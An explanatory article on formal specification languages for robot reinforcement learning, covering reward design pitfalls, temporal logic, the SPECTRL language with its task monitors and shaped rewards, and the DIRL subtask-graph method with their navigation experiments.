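# Formal specification languages for tasks and safety constraints in reinforcement learning for robots

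## Why is a reward alone a poor way to state what a robot must and must not do?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a number called a reward, and over many attempts shifts its behaviour towards whatever brought higher rewards. Roboticists use it to teach legged robots to walk and drones to fly between obstacles, often in simulation first. The designer uses the reward to express what the robot should and should not do, but a reward is an awkward way to express these requirements, especially prohibitions.

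Another way to state what a robot must and must not do is to use a formal specification language, a notation with fixed rules of meaning. A sentence in such a language, such as "never enter this region", is either true or false of any run. Computer scientists developed these languages to check software and circuits, and robotics researchers have adapted them to learned controllers. Some of these methods state a whole task for the robot to learn, while others, such as scenario-based programming, consist of small independent rules that block unwanted actions.

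### Two targets, an obstacle and a fuel tank

*A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2020) introduces the language SPECTRL with a small task. A robot must reach a target q and then a target p, while staying out of a region O and never running out of fuel. For example, a quadcopter might fly to q, take a photograph and return to its owner at p without hitting a building or draining its battery.

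The robot's state is its position and remaining fuel. Its action is a velocity, up to some limit. Because of wind or slipping wheels, the same action in the same state may lead to different next states, each with some probability. A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of the states, the actions, these transition probabilities, a rule for where runs start and usually a reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

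A policy is the function, here usually a neural network, that chooses the next action. One run of the policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions. The rewards along a trajectory add up to its return, often with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over all the trajectories the policy might produce.

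Much of the field rests on the reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal can be expressed as maximising an expected sum of rewards (discussed in Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*). Even the quadcopter's errand is hard to express this way.

### Progress and harm on one scale

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 100 for completing an errand, a penalty of 100 for entering O (which ends the run) and 0 for staying parked. A policy that enters O in 49 runs out of 100 and completes the errand in the other 51 has an average return of 2, so training favours it over parking. For parking to score higher whenever the risk of entering O exceeds one in 10,000, the penalty has to be 999,900. Any penalty implies a tolerable level of risk, even if nobody has calculated it.

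*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined nine published reward functions for self-driving cars. Seven gave a higher return to a drive that crashes halfway than to a car that never leaves its parking space. Even under the strictest of the nine, a policy could crash about 2,000 times as often as the paper's rough estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still count as acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing game, where road standards hardly apply. All eight research teams that described their design process had tuned the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

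Designers have a good reason to use lenient penalties. A robot that is just learning to drive crashes constantly, so under a severe penalty its best option is not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a competent policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as driving improves. The penalty that helps a robot learn is therefore different from the penalty that matches the requirement, and a single fixed reward can include only one of them.

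A penalty in the reward can be enough to keep a robot safe, but finding the right weight for it can be hard. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to squat without letting its base drop below 0.4 metres. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, did about as well with a correctly weighted penalty as their constrained method. But the right weight varied a great deal between tasks, and they saw no clear way to choose it beforehand. On a drone task, PPO's policy gained return at the expense of safety despite the penalties, and larger penalties made training unstable, though more careful tuning might have helped.

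### The current position is not enough

When the quadcopter is midway between q and p, it should head for p if it has already visited q, and for q otherwise. Its position and fuel level do not show whether it has visited q, so a policy that sees only those two things cannot be right in both cases. Attaching rewards to places does not solve the problem. A robot that skipped q would still receive the reward for being at p, and a reward at q encourages the robot to go back and collect it again.

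Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward defined on the robot's given state. They treated a task as a set of acceptable policies, and counted a reward as expressing the task if it makes every acceptable policy optimal and every other policy worse. For example, if a robot on a grid has its (x, y) position as its state, no reward on that state can express the task of always moving in the same direction, where any of the four directions is acceptable.

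A small example shows why a reward cannot express some tasks. Suppose there are two states with the same two actions in each, and the task is to use each action in exactly one state. Two policies do this. If both are optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so the two policies that repeat one action are also optimal, even though they fail the task. In experiments with random tasks in tiny environments, typically with four states and three actions, some tasks could not be expressed in nearly every setting tested. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) extends the analysis to tasks with several objectives, risk-sensitive tasks, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the robot could do as well as what it does.

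These results apply to rewards that depend only on the current state and action, and enlarging the state avoids the problem. With one added bit that records whether the robot has visited q, the errand becomes an ordinary MDP again. More generally, Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) explain in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a policy without memory is enough to maximise a reward in an MDP, but not always enough to satisfy a requirement about the order of events. An automaton, a small machine that changes its internal state as events occur, can supply the missing memory. One bit is easy to add by hand, but nested subtasks and alternative routes make the memory hard to design, so SPECTRL generates it from the written task.

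### A reward paid only at the end

The most faithful reward for the errand is 1 if the run satisfies the whole description and 0 otherwise, but it is very hard to learn from. If a robot flying at random finds q in one run out of 100, and then finds p in one out of 100 of those, 9,999 runs in 10,000 earn zero, and the robot can't tell from the reward which of them came closer.

Designers therefore add partial credit, for instance for getting nearer to q. This is called reward shaping. Abel and colleagues distinguish a reward that lays "bread crumbs" for the learner from one that defines the task. Mixing the two is risky. If the robot gets credit for approaching q and loses none for retreating, it can collect unlimited reward by flying in circles. Subtler problems are more common. For example, one driving reward penalised lane changes, which also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic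 pedestrian. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 publications they reviewed used shaping. They examined eight of those 13 closely, and none explicitly separated the shaping terms from the true reward. Some forms of shaping provably leave the set of optimal policies unchanged, but designers can use them only if they have stated the true objective separately.

### Writing the requirement as a formula

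A specification states what the robot must and must not do separately from the reward. It combines predicates, which are true-or-false tests on a single state, into a statement that is true or false of a whole trajectory. For example, the predicate "at q" holds when the robot is within some small distance of q, and "outside O" holds when its position is not in O. A labelling function maps each state, or each set of sensor readings, to the predicates that hold there.

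Temporal logic, the best-known family of languages for this, has operators for time:

- "always A" holds if A is true now and at every later step.
- "eventually A" holds if A is true now or at some later step.
- "A until B" holds if B becomes true at some step and A is true at every step before it.

The errand then reads:

eventually (at q and eventually at p) and always (outside O and fuel > 0)

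Unlike the English, the formula makes clear that the robot may pass over p on its way to q, as long as it returns to p afterward. A designer who wants to forbid that adds "(not at p) until at q". The same notation can express longer sets of requirements. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must keep visiting two offices forever, stay out of the conference room while it is occupied, and visit the break room at least once.

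The two halves of the errand formula differ in kind. "Always outside O" is a safety property: nothing bad ever happens. If a trajectory breaks it, there is a moment at which it does so, and nothing afterwards can repair the damage. Goodall and colleagues call the trajectory up to such a moment a bad prefix, and define a safety property as one whose every violation contains a bad prefix. A simple automaton can therefore watch the run and raise an alarm at the exact step. "Eventually at p" is a liveness property: something good happens at some point. No finite stretch of flying refutes it, since the robot might still arrive. (Add a deadline, "at p within 500 steps", and it turns into a safety property, because step 500 can settle the matter.)

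Rules that block actions work much better for prohibitions than for goals, because a parked robot with fuel in its tank satisfies every "always" clause in the formula without ever doing the job.

### Three meanings of "the constraint holds"

A formula is true or false of one trajectory, but a policy produces many, so we also need to specify how reliably the formula must hold across them. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) ranks the options by strength. The strongest requires the constraint to hold at every step of every possible run. The next requires it to hold with at least a stated probability. At the weakest level, training only encourages the constraint to hold, or keeps its expected total cost within a limit.

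A safety probability can apply to each time step, as in the formula that Brunke and colleagues give, or to the whole trajectory, as in the one from Goodall and colleagues. The difference can be large. A humanoid that chooses 50 actions a second takes 500 steps in ten seconds. If each step is safe with probability 99.9 per cent, and steps are independent, the whole run is safe with probability 0.999 to the power 500, about 61 per cent.

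Averages are weaker still. Take a budget of one violation per episode (one training or test run) and two policies, each run 100 times:

| | Violations | Average per episode | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | one in every episode | 1 | 100 of 100 |
| Policy B | 100 in one episode, none in the rest | 1 | 1 of 100 |

Both meet the budget, although policy A never completes an episode without a violation. Mestres and colleagues use the fact that the probability of at least one violation in an episode is at most the expected number of violations. A budget of 0.05 therefore ensures that at most 5 per cent of episodes contain a violation, but a budget of 1 guarantees nothing about that share. A low probability of violation does not ensure a low expected number, so a budget of 0.05 rules out policy B even though it violates in only 1 per cent of episodes. The share of episodes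 with any violation is therefore the figure to look for in an experiment, and Mestres and colleagues report it.

Discounting can further weaken a limit on violations, since a policy may lower its discounted total by delaying them. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision that is certain to happen at step 500 counts as less than 0.007 of a collision.

A guarantee of safety "with high probability" can refer to expected cost rather than the cost of each run. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), with high probability, every policy chosen for execution during learning keeps its expected cost within the limit, but any single run may still exceed it.

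If costs are never negative and the budget for average cost is zero, violations have probability zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that the budget should be zero because any positive budget writes an arbitrary "acceptable risk" into the requirement. It also concedes that learners need some violations to make progress, and that the number needed varies widely between tasks.

### Four places where a rule can act

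The designer can put "keep out of O" in the reward, as a penalty for each step spent in O. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, classifies this as a soft constraint because the learner can still try every action. The main advantage of the penalty is that it doesn't require a model of the robot or its surroundings.

The rule can instead be a constraint on training. The task reward stays free of penalties, a separate cost counts the steps in O, and the algorithm looks for the best policy whose expected total cost stays within a budget. This is a constrained MDP, and by default it limits the cost only on average. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy within its budget may still take isolated unsafe actions. Its method therefore turns the remaining budget into a limit on each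 action as the robot runs.

That amounts to a filter on actions, the third place for the rule. The policy proposes a velocity, and a separate component passes it on or replaces it before it reaches the motors. A filter can make the rule hold on every run, but only to the extent that its model of the robot is accurate. If the robot has momentum, the filter must also predict several steps ahead, because braking takes time. Goodall and colleagues distinguish hard guarantees, which apply where the safety-relevant dynamics are known exactly, from high-confidence or empirically calibrated ones, which apply where the model is learned.

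Last, the designer can check the policy after training. Manganaris and colleagues describe the aim as proving that the network's trajectories satisfy the specification from every starting state in some set. Falsification, which takes less computation, searches for a run that violates the specification, but finding none does not prove that the policy always satisfies it. Neither method repairs the policy, so if a check fails, the designer has to go back to one of the other three places.

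Designers can combine soft and hard methods. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends soft shaping during training and a hard filter during operation. According to the review, hard methods need accurate models and make the robot overcautious. These drawbacks are worth accepting where one violation would be a catastrophe, but less so in a simulator, where a crash does no damage.

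## How does a composable specification language turn a written task into something a robot can learn?

In SPECTRL, a small specification language, the designer writes a task as a formula. A compiler turns the formula into a reward and a memory, which a standard learning algorithm uses to train a policy. Jothimurugan and colleagues start from the idea that people often have a sequence of high-level steps in mind, such as going to the next room, picking up a box and bringing it back. The designer writes down the steps and the constraints, and the robot learns the movements through reinforcement learning. *Decoupled Behavioral Cloning for Scalable Inductive Generalization in RL from Specifications* (2026) still uses SPECTRL to state its tasks.

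The quadcopter's errand takes one line:

achieve (reach q; reach p) ensuring (avoid O and fuel > 0)

### Four ways to build a task

The smallest units of the language are atomic predicates, such as "reach q" and "avoid O". "Reach q" is true when the robot is less than 1 unit from q in every coordinate, so the target is a box around q. Designers can use any true-or-false function of the state as an atomic predicate, and can join predicates with "and" and "or". The language has no "not", so designers have to define a negation as an atomic predicate, as with "avoid O".

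A specification, written φ, takes one of four forms, where b is any predicate:

- "achieve b" is true of a trajectory if b holds at some step.
- "φ ensuring b" is true if the trajectory satisfies φ and b holds at every step.
- "φ1; φ2" is true if there is a way to split the trajectory in two so that the first part satisfies φ1 and the second satisfies φ2.
- "φ1 or φ2" is true if the trajectory satisfies at least one of the two.

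"Achieve" and "ensuring" correspond to "eventually" and "always" in temporal logic. Each form can contain the others, so a designer can limit a constraint to part of a task. In the errand, "ensuring" covers both legs. In the next line, where P is the box around p, it covers only the first:

(achieve reach q ensuring avoid P); achieve reach p

This forbids the robot to pass over p on its way to q, which needed an "until" in temporal logic.

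Small details of the definitions affect what counts as safe. In the original paper, "every step" excludes the last state of the trajectory, so a robot could enter O on its final step and still satisfy the formula. Jothimurugan's doctoral dissertation, *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2023), changes the definition to include the last state. It also covers runs with no fixed end, which satisfy a specification as soon as an initial part of the run does. A quadcopter that returns to its owner and then hits the building has therefore still completed the errand. In a run of fixed length, the constraint applies through the last step.

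Training aims to find a policy whose trajectories satisfy the specification with the highest possible probability. In *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial with the same title as the dissertation, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) prove that, for runs of fixed length, a policy that maximises the reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure also maximises this probability. Since that reward is hard to learn from, SPECTRL replaces it with a graded one.

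### From true or false to a score

Quantitative semantics give each trajectory a number instead of labeling it true or false. The designer first supplies a score for each atomic predicate. The score must be above 0 exactly when the predicate is true, and should grow with the margin by which the predicate holds. For "reach q" the score can be 1 minus the distance to q, for "avoid O" the distance to O, and for "fuel > 0" the remaining fuel. Distance is the largest difference in any coordinate.

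The combined score is the minimum of the individual scores when everything must hold ("and", "every step") and the maximum when one success is enough ("or", "some step"). *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) gives an example in which a number s must eventually fall below 10 and the trajectory is 11, then 5. The scores are 10 − 11 = −1 and 10 − 5 = 5. The maximum is 5, so the trajectory satisfies the requirement with a margin of 5.

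The same rules give a score to each SPECTRL form:

| Form | Score of a trajectory |
|---|---|
| achieve b | the highest score of b at any step |
| φ ensuring b | the lowest of φ's score and b's scores at all steps |
| φ1; φ2 | the lower of the two parts' scores, for the split that makes this highest |
| φ1 or φ2 | the higher of the two scores |

A trajectory satisfies the specification exactly when its score is above 0.

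Suppose the quadcopter comes within 0.4 of q and later within 0.3 of p. It never gets closer to O than 0.5, and its fuel never falls below 1.2. The four scores are 0.6, 0.7, 0.5 and 1.2, and the run's score is the minimum, 0.5. If the quadcopter enters O, its distance to O is 0, so the run scores 0 and fails.

Because the score is a minimum, only the weakest part of the run affects it. Flying closer to q would not improve this run's score, but staying further from O would, until the score reached 0.6. The minimum also compares distance with fuel, although the two have different units. If the designer measured fuel in units ten times as large, the same tank would score 0.12 instead of 1.2. The run would still satisfy the formula, but fuel would now be its weakest part, and the reward would encourage the robot to save fuel rather than keep away from O. Designers who use SPECTRL don't choose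 a penalty weight, but scaling the predicates is a similar choice.

The score for "avoid O" is also 0 everywhere inside O, so clipping a corner costs as much as flying through the middle.

Li and colleagues use a score of this kind directly as the reward, in a language called truncated linear temporal logic (TLTL). This is a problem for tasks with several stages, because the best way to split a trajectory into stages is clear only after the run, but the policy needs this split during the run to determine whether to head for q or for p.

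### The task monitor

SPECTRL solves this problem with a task monitor, an automaton that tracks which subtasks the robot has completed. The monitor also has registers, which store numbers that show how well the robot has done so far. For the errand, the paper draws a monitor with four states:

| Monitor state | Meaning | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the robot has not yet reached q | the robot is in the box around q |
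| 2 | the robot has reached q | registers x1, x3 and x4 are all above 0 |
| 3 | the robot is on its way to p | the robot is in the box around p |
| 4 | the robot has reached p | none, as this is the final state |

Register x1 stores the score for "reach q" when the monitor leaves state 1, and x2 stores the score for "reach p" when it enters state 4. Both start at 0. Registers x3 and x4 start at infinity and can only decrease, with x3 holding the shortest distance to O so far and x4 the lowest fuel level. In state 4, the reward is the minimum of the four registers. An extra transition leads directly from state 2 to state 4 so that the check between the two legs does not use up a time step.

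During training, the policy takes as input the robot's position and fuel level, the monitor state and the registers. The monitor state keeps track of what the robot has already done, which its position and fuel level don't show.

The policy also chooses when a subtask counts as done. Suppose the robot has just entered the box around q and is 0.9 from its centre. If the monitor moves on now, x1 becomes 0.1 and the run can never score more than 0.1. If the robot first flies to within 0.2 of q, x1 becomes 0.8, but the detour takes time and fuel and may bring the robot closer to O. Because neither choice is always better, SPECTRL gives every action two parts, a velocity and a monitor transition, where staying in the same monitor state is one of the options. For each monitor state, the policy has a separate small neural network that outputs one velocity, and a number for each transition. The monitor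 takes the transition with the highest number among those whose conditions hold. The policy also chooses between the branches of an "or" by picking a transition. After training, the robot keeps the monitor as part of its controller.

The compiler builds a monitor from the parts of the formula, much as other software turns a search pattern into an automaton:

- For "achieve b" it makes two states and a register for the score of b.
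- For "φ1; φ2" it connects the end of the first monitor to the second, on condition that the first part's score is above 0.
- For "φ1 or φ2" it merges the two starting states.
- For "φ ensuring b" it adds a register for the lowest score of b so far and includes that register in the final minimum.

The general rule for "ensuring" adds no condition to any transition. The monitor drawn for the errand is a little stricter because it also checks x3 and x4 before the second leg. Both versions give a positive reward only to runs that never break the constraint.

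### Partial credit for unfinished runs

So far, only runs that reach the final monitor state have a useful reward. All others score minus infinity, which would include nearly every run of an untrained policy. SPECTRL therefore gives unfinished runs partial credit, first for the number of stages completed and then for how close the robot came to completing the next one.

The depth d of a monitor state is the number of transitions on the longest path to it from the start. In the errand, states 1 to 4 have depths 0 to 3, so the greatest depth, D, is 3. Closeness is the score of the condition for leaving the current monitor state. In state 1 it is 1 minus the distance to q, so a robot that never gets nearer to q than 5 units has a best closeness of −4. If several transitions lead out of a state, the highest score counts. An unfinished run then receives

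best closeness in the last monitor state + 2 × C_u × (d − D) + C_l

C_u is at least as large as the absolute value of any closeness, and C_l is below the reward of every finished run. If C_u = 10, C_l = −10 and the best closeness is −4, a run that ends at depth 0 scores −4 + 20 × (0 − 3) − 10 = −74. A run with the same closeness that ends at depth 1 scores −4 + 20 × (1 − 3) − 10 = −54.

The factor of 2 prevents closeness from outweighing a completed stage. Closeness lies between −10 and 10, so it can change the reward by at most 20, the same as one level of depth. The best possible unfinished run has depth 2 and closeness 10, so it scores 10 − 20 − 10 = −20. That is below C_l, so every finished run scores higher.

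This design also prevents the robot from collecting unlimited credit by flying in circles. Each run receives one reward, based on the closest the robot gets to q, so approaching q again earns nothing extra. The monitor never returns to an earlier state, so the robot can't repeat a completed subtask for credit either.

Straight-line distance can still mislead the learner. A reviewer of the paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019) asked what happens when there are physical barriers. If a long wall stands between the robot and q, a policy that flies up to the wall and stops may score higher than one that has begun to learn the way around. A designer can use another measure, such as the length of the shortest clear route, but then needs to know the map. More generally, Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025) observe in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*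 that users often write specifications that are logically correct but give the learner too little guidance.

### What the theorems guarantee

Jothimurugan and colleagues prove two theorems. The first is that a trajectory satisfies the specification exactly when some sequence of monitor transitions gives it a reward above 0, before partial credit is added. The policy still has to choose those transitions. If the robot flies through both boxes but the policy never advances the monitor, the trajectory satisfies the specification but is rewarded as if the task were unfinished.

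The second theorem guarantees that if one run had a higher reward than another before the compiler added partial credit, it still does afterwards. It also guarantees that when two unfinished runs end at different depths, the deeper one scores at least as high.

In a deterministic MDP, where the same action in the same state always has the same result, this is enough to preserve the optimal policy. Each policy produces a single trajectory from a given start, so the best policy is the one that produces the best trajectory. If the robot can satisfy the specification, a trajectory that does so has the highest reward.

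When wind or slipping wheels make a robot's motion random, the same policy can produce many trajectories, so the learner compares policies by their average reward. Reward shaping can preserve the ranking of individual trajectories without preserving the ranking of these averages. Jothimurugan and colleagues therefore offer only experimental evidence that their shaping works for stochastic MDPs.

Even without partial credit, the policy with the highest average score may not be the one most likely to satisfy the specification. Suppose policy A finishes every run and always passes O at a distance of 0.1, while policy B takes a route on which the wind matters more:

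| | Runs that satisfy the errand | Score of those runs | Other runs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 100% | 0.1 | none | 0.1 |
| Policy B | 60% | 0.5 | 40% enter O and score 0 | 0.3 |

Policy B has three times the average score, although it enters O in 40 per cent of its runs. A high average can come from wide margins in the successful runs rather than from many successes.

*Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016) treats maximising the probability of satisfaction and maximising the expected score as separate problems. In two simulated navigation tasks, *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Aksaray and colleagues, 2015) found that learning to maximise the score did better on both measures than learning to maximise the probability. This may be because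 a graded score is easier to learn from. The result comes from two case studies, so a designer who cares about the probability should measure it directly.

### "Ensuring" does not block any action

In SPECTRL, "ensuring" only changes the reward, by adding a register to the monitor and a term to the final minimum. The robot can still fly into O at any moment, during training or afterwards, because the check between monitor states 2 and 3 only controls whether the monitor can advance.

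The reward can even favour a safety violation. Suppose one robot reaches q safely, then flies through the building O to p. It reaches the final monitor state with a reward of 0. Another robot reaches q safely, then hovers outside O until time runs out. With the constants above, its reward is at most −20. Both runs fail the specification, so an objective based only on the probability of success would score them equally, but SPECTRL's reward pushes the learner towards the run through the building.

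When outcomes are random, the same feature can favour the policy that satisfies the specification less often. Compare a cautious policy with a reckless one, using the same constants:

- The cautious policy never enters O. It completes 95 per cent of its runs with a score of 0.5. In the other 5 per cent it runs out of time 2 units from p, at depth 2, and scores −1 − 20 − 10 = −31. Its average is about −1.1.
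- The reckless policy always reaches p but enters O in 30 per cent of its runs, which score 0. The other 70 per cent score 0.5, so its average is 0.35.

The learner chooses the reckless policy, which satisfies the specification in 70 per cent of runs, over the one that satisfies it in 95 per cent. Smaller constants would reduce the effect, but C_u has to be at least as large as any closeness value, so it can't be much below 10 on a map 10 units across. These invented policies show what the formula permits, not what SPECTRL usually learns.

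Once the robot has entered O, it also has little incentive to leave, because register x3 stays at 0 for the rest of the run and more time in O adds no further penalty. "Ensuring" is therefore a soft constraint, like a hand-written penalty, but it has the advantage that the compiler derives it from a formula that anyone can check separately against the robot's trajectories.

### Seven navigation tasks

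Jothimurugan and colleagues tested SPECTRL on a simulated robot that moves in a plane. It starts at (5, 0) with 7 units of fuel and has 40 steps. In each step it can move up to 1 unit in each coordinate, plus random noise. The obstacle O is a square from 4 to 6 in both coordinates, directly between the start and the first target at (5, 10). Fuel use grows with speed and with distance from the vertical axis, so passing O on the left uses less fuel.

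Every task includes "avoid O", but only the second has a fuel constraint. The last column counts the training runs, out of five, in which the probability of satisfying the specification came close to 100 per cent:

| Task | Targets, in order | Runs near 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 10) | 5 |
| 2 | (5, 10), with fuel > 0 | 5 |
| 3 | (5, 10), (5, 0) | 5 |
| 4 | (5, 10) or (10, 0), then (10, 10) | 5 |
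| 5 | (5, 10), (5, 0), (10, 0) | 5 |
| 6 | (5, 10), (5, 0), (10, 0), (10, 10) | 4 |
| 7 | (5, 10), (5, 0), (10, 0), (10, 10), (0, 0) | 4 |

The seventh task leaves little room for error because its five legs take more than 36 of the 40 steps, even at full speed and without noise.

The learning algorithm was augmented random search, which makes small random changes to a network's weights and moves the weights towards the changes that raised the reward. The experiment compared SPECTRL with TLTL, trained with the same algorithm, and with the constrained cross-entropy method (CCE), a learning algorithm for tasks with constraints. TLTL did about as well as SPECTRL on tasks 1, 3 and 4, at least in some runs, but learned tasks 1 and 4 more slowly. CCE got worse when the second task added the fuel constraint.

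Both baselines did poorly on tasks 5 to 7, which need memory. In task 5, a robot at (5, 0) should go up if it has not yet visited (5, 10) and right if it has. The baselines used a single network whose only input was the robot's current state, so the action it chose could not depend on whether the robot had visited (5, 10). TLTL coped with task 3, which also has two stages, possibly because a robot can go up on one side of O and come down on the other, so its position alone can be enough to determine which way to go.

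The results on the longer tasks show that memory helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from the rest of SPECTRL. One NeurIPS reviewer suggested that adding some history to TLTL's state might be a small change, but the paper does not test this. It does test SPECTRL without partial credit. That version learned nothing unless it happened to sample a policy that reached the final monitor state, and the difference from full SPECTRL was greatest on tasks 5 to 7.

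The paper's introduction reports a success rate of at least 97 per cent on every task. That rate can't hold for every training run, because one run in five on tasks 6 and 7 did not get close to 100 per cent. The plotted curves average the middle three of the five runs, so they omit the failed ones. With so few runs, the failure rate of one in five is very uncertain.

The success rate also does not distinguish between entering O and stopping short of the last target. Both count as failures, so at a success rate of 97 per cent, the robot could have entered O in 3 per cent of runs or in none. The paper does not report the two kinds of failure separately or count how often the robot entered O during training.

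### Cart-pole and longer tasks

Jothimurugan and colleagues also tried cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a cart balances a pole. The task was to move the cart right to position 0.5 and then back to 0 while keeping the pole within 12 degrees of vertical. SPECTRL learned the task faster than TLTL, and CCE did not learn it. The learning curves are averages over three runs.

The reviewers found the evidence weak. One called the tasks relatively simple and noted that the TLTL work had included a real robot arm, which Li and colleagues taught to place toast. The submitted version had no baselines for cart-pole. NeurIPS (2019) accepted the paper but asked for changes before publication, especially to the cart-pole results, and the published version includes those baselines.

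In the navigation experiments, the number of training runs that SPECTRL needed grew at a manageable rate as the sequences got longer. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) used SPECTRL as a baseline on harder tasks in a simulated building with 16 rooms. Each segment of a task required the robot to reach either of two rooms and then a third, while avoiding obstacles. SPECTRL did not succeed at tasks with more than one segment. According to the paper, this is because SPECTRL does not divide the learning problem into simpler ones or plan which route through the subtasks to take.

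## How can a learner exploit or refine the structure of a specification?

SPECTRL turns a whole task into one reward. DIRL, which Jothimurugan and colleagues compared with SPECTRL in the 16-room building, uses the same language but divides the task into subtasks. It trains a separate policy for each subtask and searches for the sequence of subtasks most likely to succeed.

### From text to graph

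DIRL first translates the specification into an abstract graph. Each vertex is a region of states for the robot to reach, and each edge is the subtask of getting from one region to the next while satisfying a safety condition. The quadcopter's task becomes a chain of three vertices: the start, the box around q and the box around p. Both edges have the safety condition "outside O and fuel > 0".

The translation has one rule for each form in the language:

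- "Achieve b" gives a start vertex and a vertex for the region where b holds, with an edge between them that has no safety condition.
- "φ ensuring b" takes the graph of φ, adds b to the condition on every edge and removes from each target region the states where b is false.
- "φ1; φ2" connects the final regions of the first graph to the first regions of the second.
- "φ1 or φ2" merges the two start vertices.

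The graph has no loops, and it has at most one more vertex than the specification has operators. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that a trajectory satisfies the specification exactly when it follows some path from the start to a final region and satisfies the condition on each edge of that path. The policy for a single edge does not need a record of earlier subtasks, because the controller tracks which edge the robot is on.

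### Finding the path most likely to succeed

In one of the paper's examples, a robot starts in the bottom-left room of a nine-room building. It must visit either the top-left or the bottom-right room, and then the top-right room. An obstacle stands on the way to the top-left room. The way to the bottom-right room is clear, but walls block the direct route from there to the top-right. DIRL builds the abstract graph from the specification's text alone, so the graph contains both paths but no information about the walls, which the robot has to discover by trial and error.

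DIRL gives each edge a weight equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the edge's policy succeeds. An edge that always succeeds has weight 0, and one that never succeeds has infinite weight. Because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, the path with the lowest total weight has the highest product of success probabilities. DIRL can therefore find this path with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method.

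Here is how the search works with some invented success rates:

| Edge | Success rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| start to top-left | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| top-left to top-right | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| start to bottom-right | 0.99 | 0.010 |
| bottom-right to top-right | 0 | infinite |

1. DIRL trains policies for the two edges that leave the start.
2. The bottom-right room is the cheapest to reach, so DIRL trains the edge from there to the top-right room. The policy never gets through.
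3. The top-left room is the next cheapest. DIRL trains the edge from there to the top-right room, which brings the total cost of that path to 0.328.
4. The top-right room is now the cheapest vertex left, and it is the final one. DIRL returns the path through the top-left room, which succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

A learner that chose the easier first leg would have gone to the bottom-right room and got stuck. In the nine-room experiments, none of the other algorithms learned this task.

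DIRL also reduces training by learning an edge only when the search requires its cost. If a third room were reachable with probability 0.5, its cost would be 0.693. The search would end at a cost of 0.328 without training any edge out of that room, because even a perfect second leg from there could not raise the path's success rate above 0.5.

### Why each leg starts where the last one ended

DIRL can't train the second leg properly without first determining the states in which the first leg ends. The box around q, for example, includes states with every possible fuel level. If training started from random states in the box, many of them with a full tank, the policy might learn to take a wide detour around O. A robot that arrived from the first leg with little fuel would then run out on the way.

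DIRL therefore runs the policies it has already trained, records the states in which they arrive, and uses those as starting states both to train the next policy and to measure its success rate. This makes the 0.8 in the example the probability that the second leg succeeds given that the first one did, so multiplying it by 0.9 gives the probability of completing both.

Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that a path with total cost c satisfies the specification with probability at least e^(−c). The true probability can be higher, because a run that doesn't complete the planned legs may still satisfy the specification another way. The theorem applies to the true success probabilities, but DIRL has to estimate them from test runs. With 1,000 runs, an estimate of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.013.

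A leg succeeds only if the robot satisfies the safety condition until it arrives, so the other 28 per cent of runs in the example may include some where the robot collided and some where it never arrived.

During training, each policy gets a graded reward at every step, equal to the score for reaching the target plus the safety score whenever that is negative. This again lets progress offset harm, so a policy may learn to cut through O. However, the search uses the policy's actual success rate, which counts such runs as failures. The designer also has to choose a safety score that is negative inside O, because the distance to O, which SPECTRL used, is 0 there and would add no penalty.

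### Sixteen rooms and a robot arm

The 16-room experiment had five tasks, ranging from half a segment to four segments. Jothimurugan and colleagues compared DIRL with SPECTRL, TLTL, two methods based on reward machines (automata that issue rewards as the robot completes subtasks) and R-AVI, which, like DIRL, plans over a graph. None of the other methods got beyond the second task, which has one segment. DIRL learned all five, and did so again when some of the doors were blocked. R-AVI retrains every edge several times from different starting states, whereas DIRL trains each edge at most once.

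The number of training steps that DIRL needed to reach a given success rate grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges in the graph. One might expect faster growth, because failures accumulate along a path. A path through four segments has eight legs, so the robot must complete each leg about 98.7 per cent of the time to complete the whole path 90 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per leg, it would complete the path only 66 per cent of the time. The simulation may have made high rates easier to reach, since the robot moved exactly as commanded.

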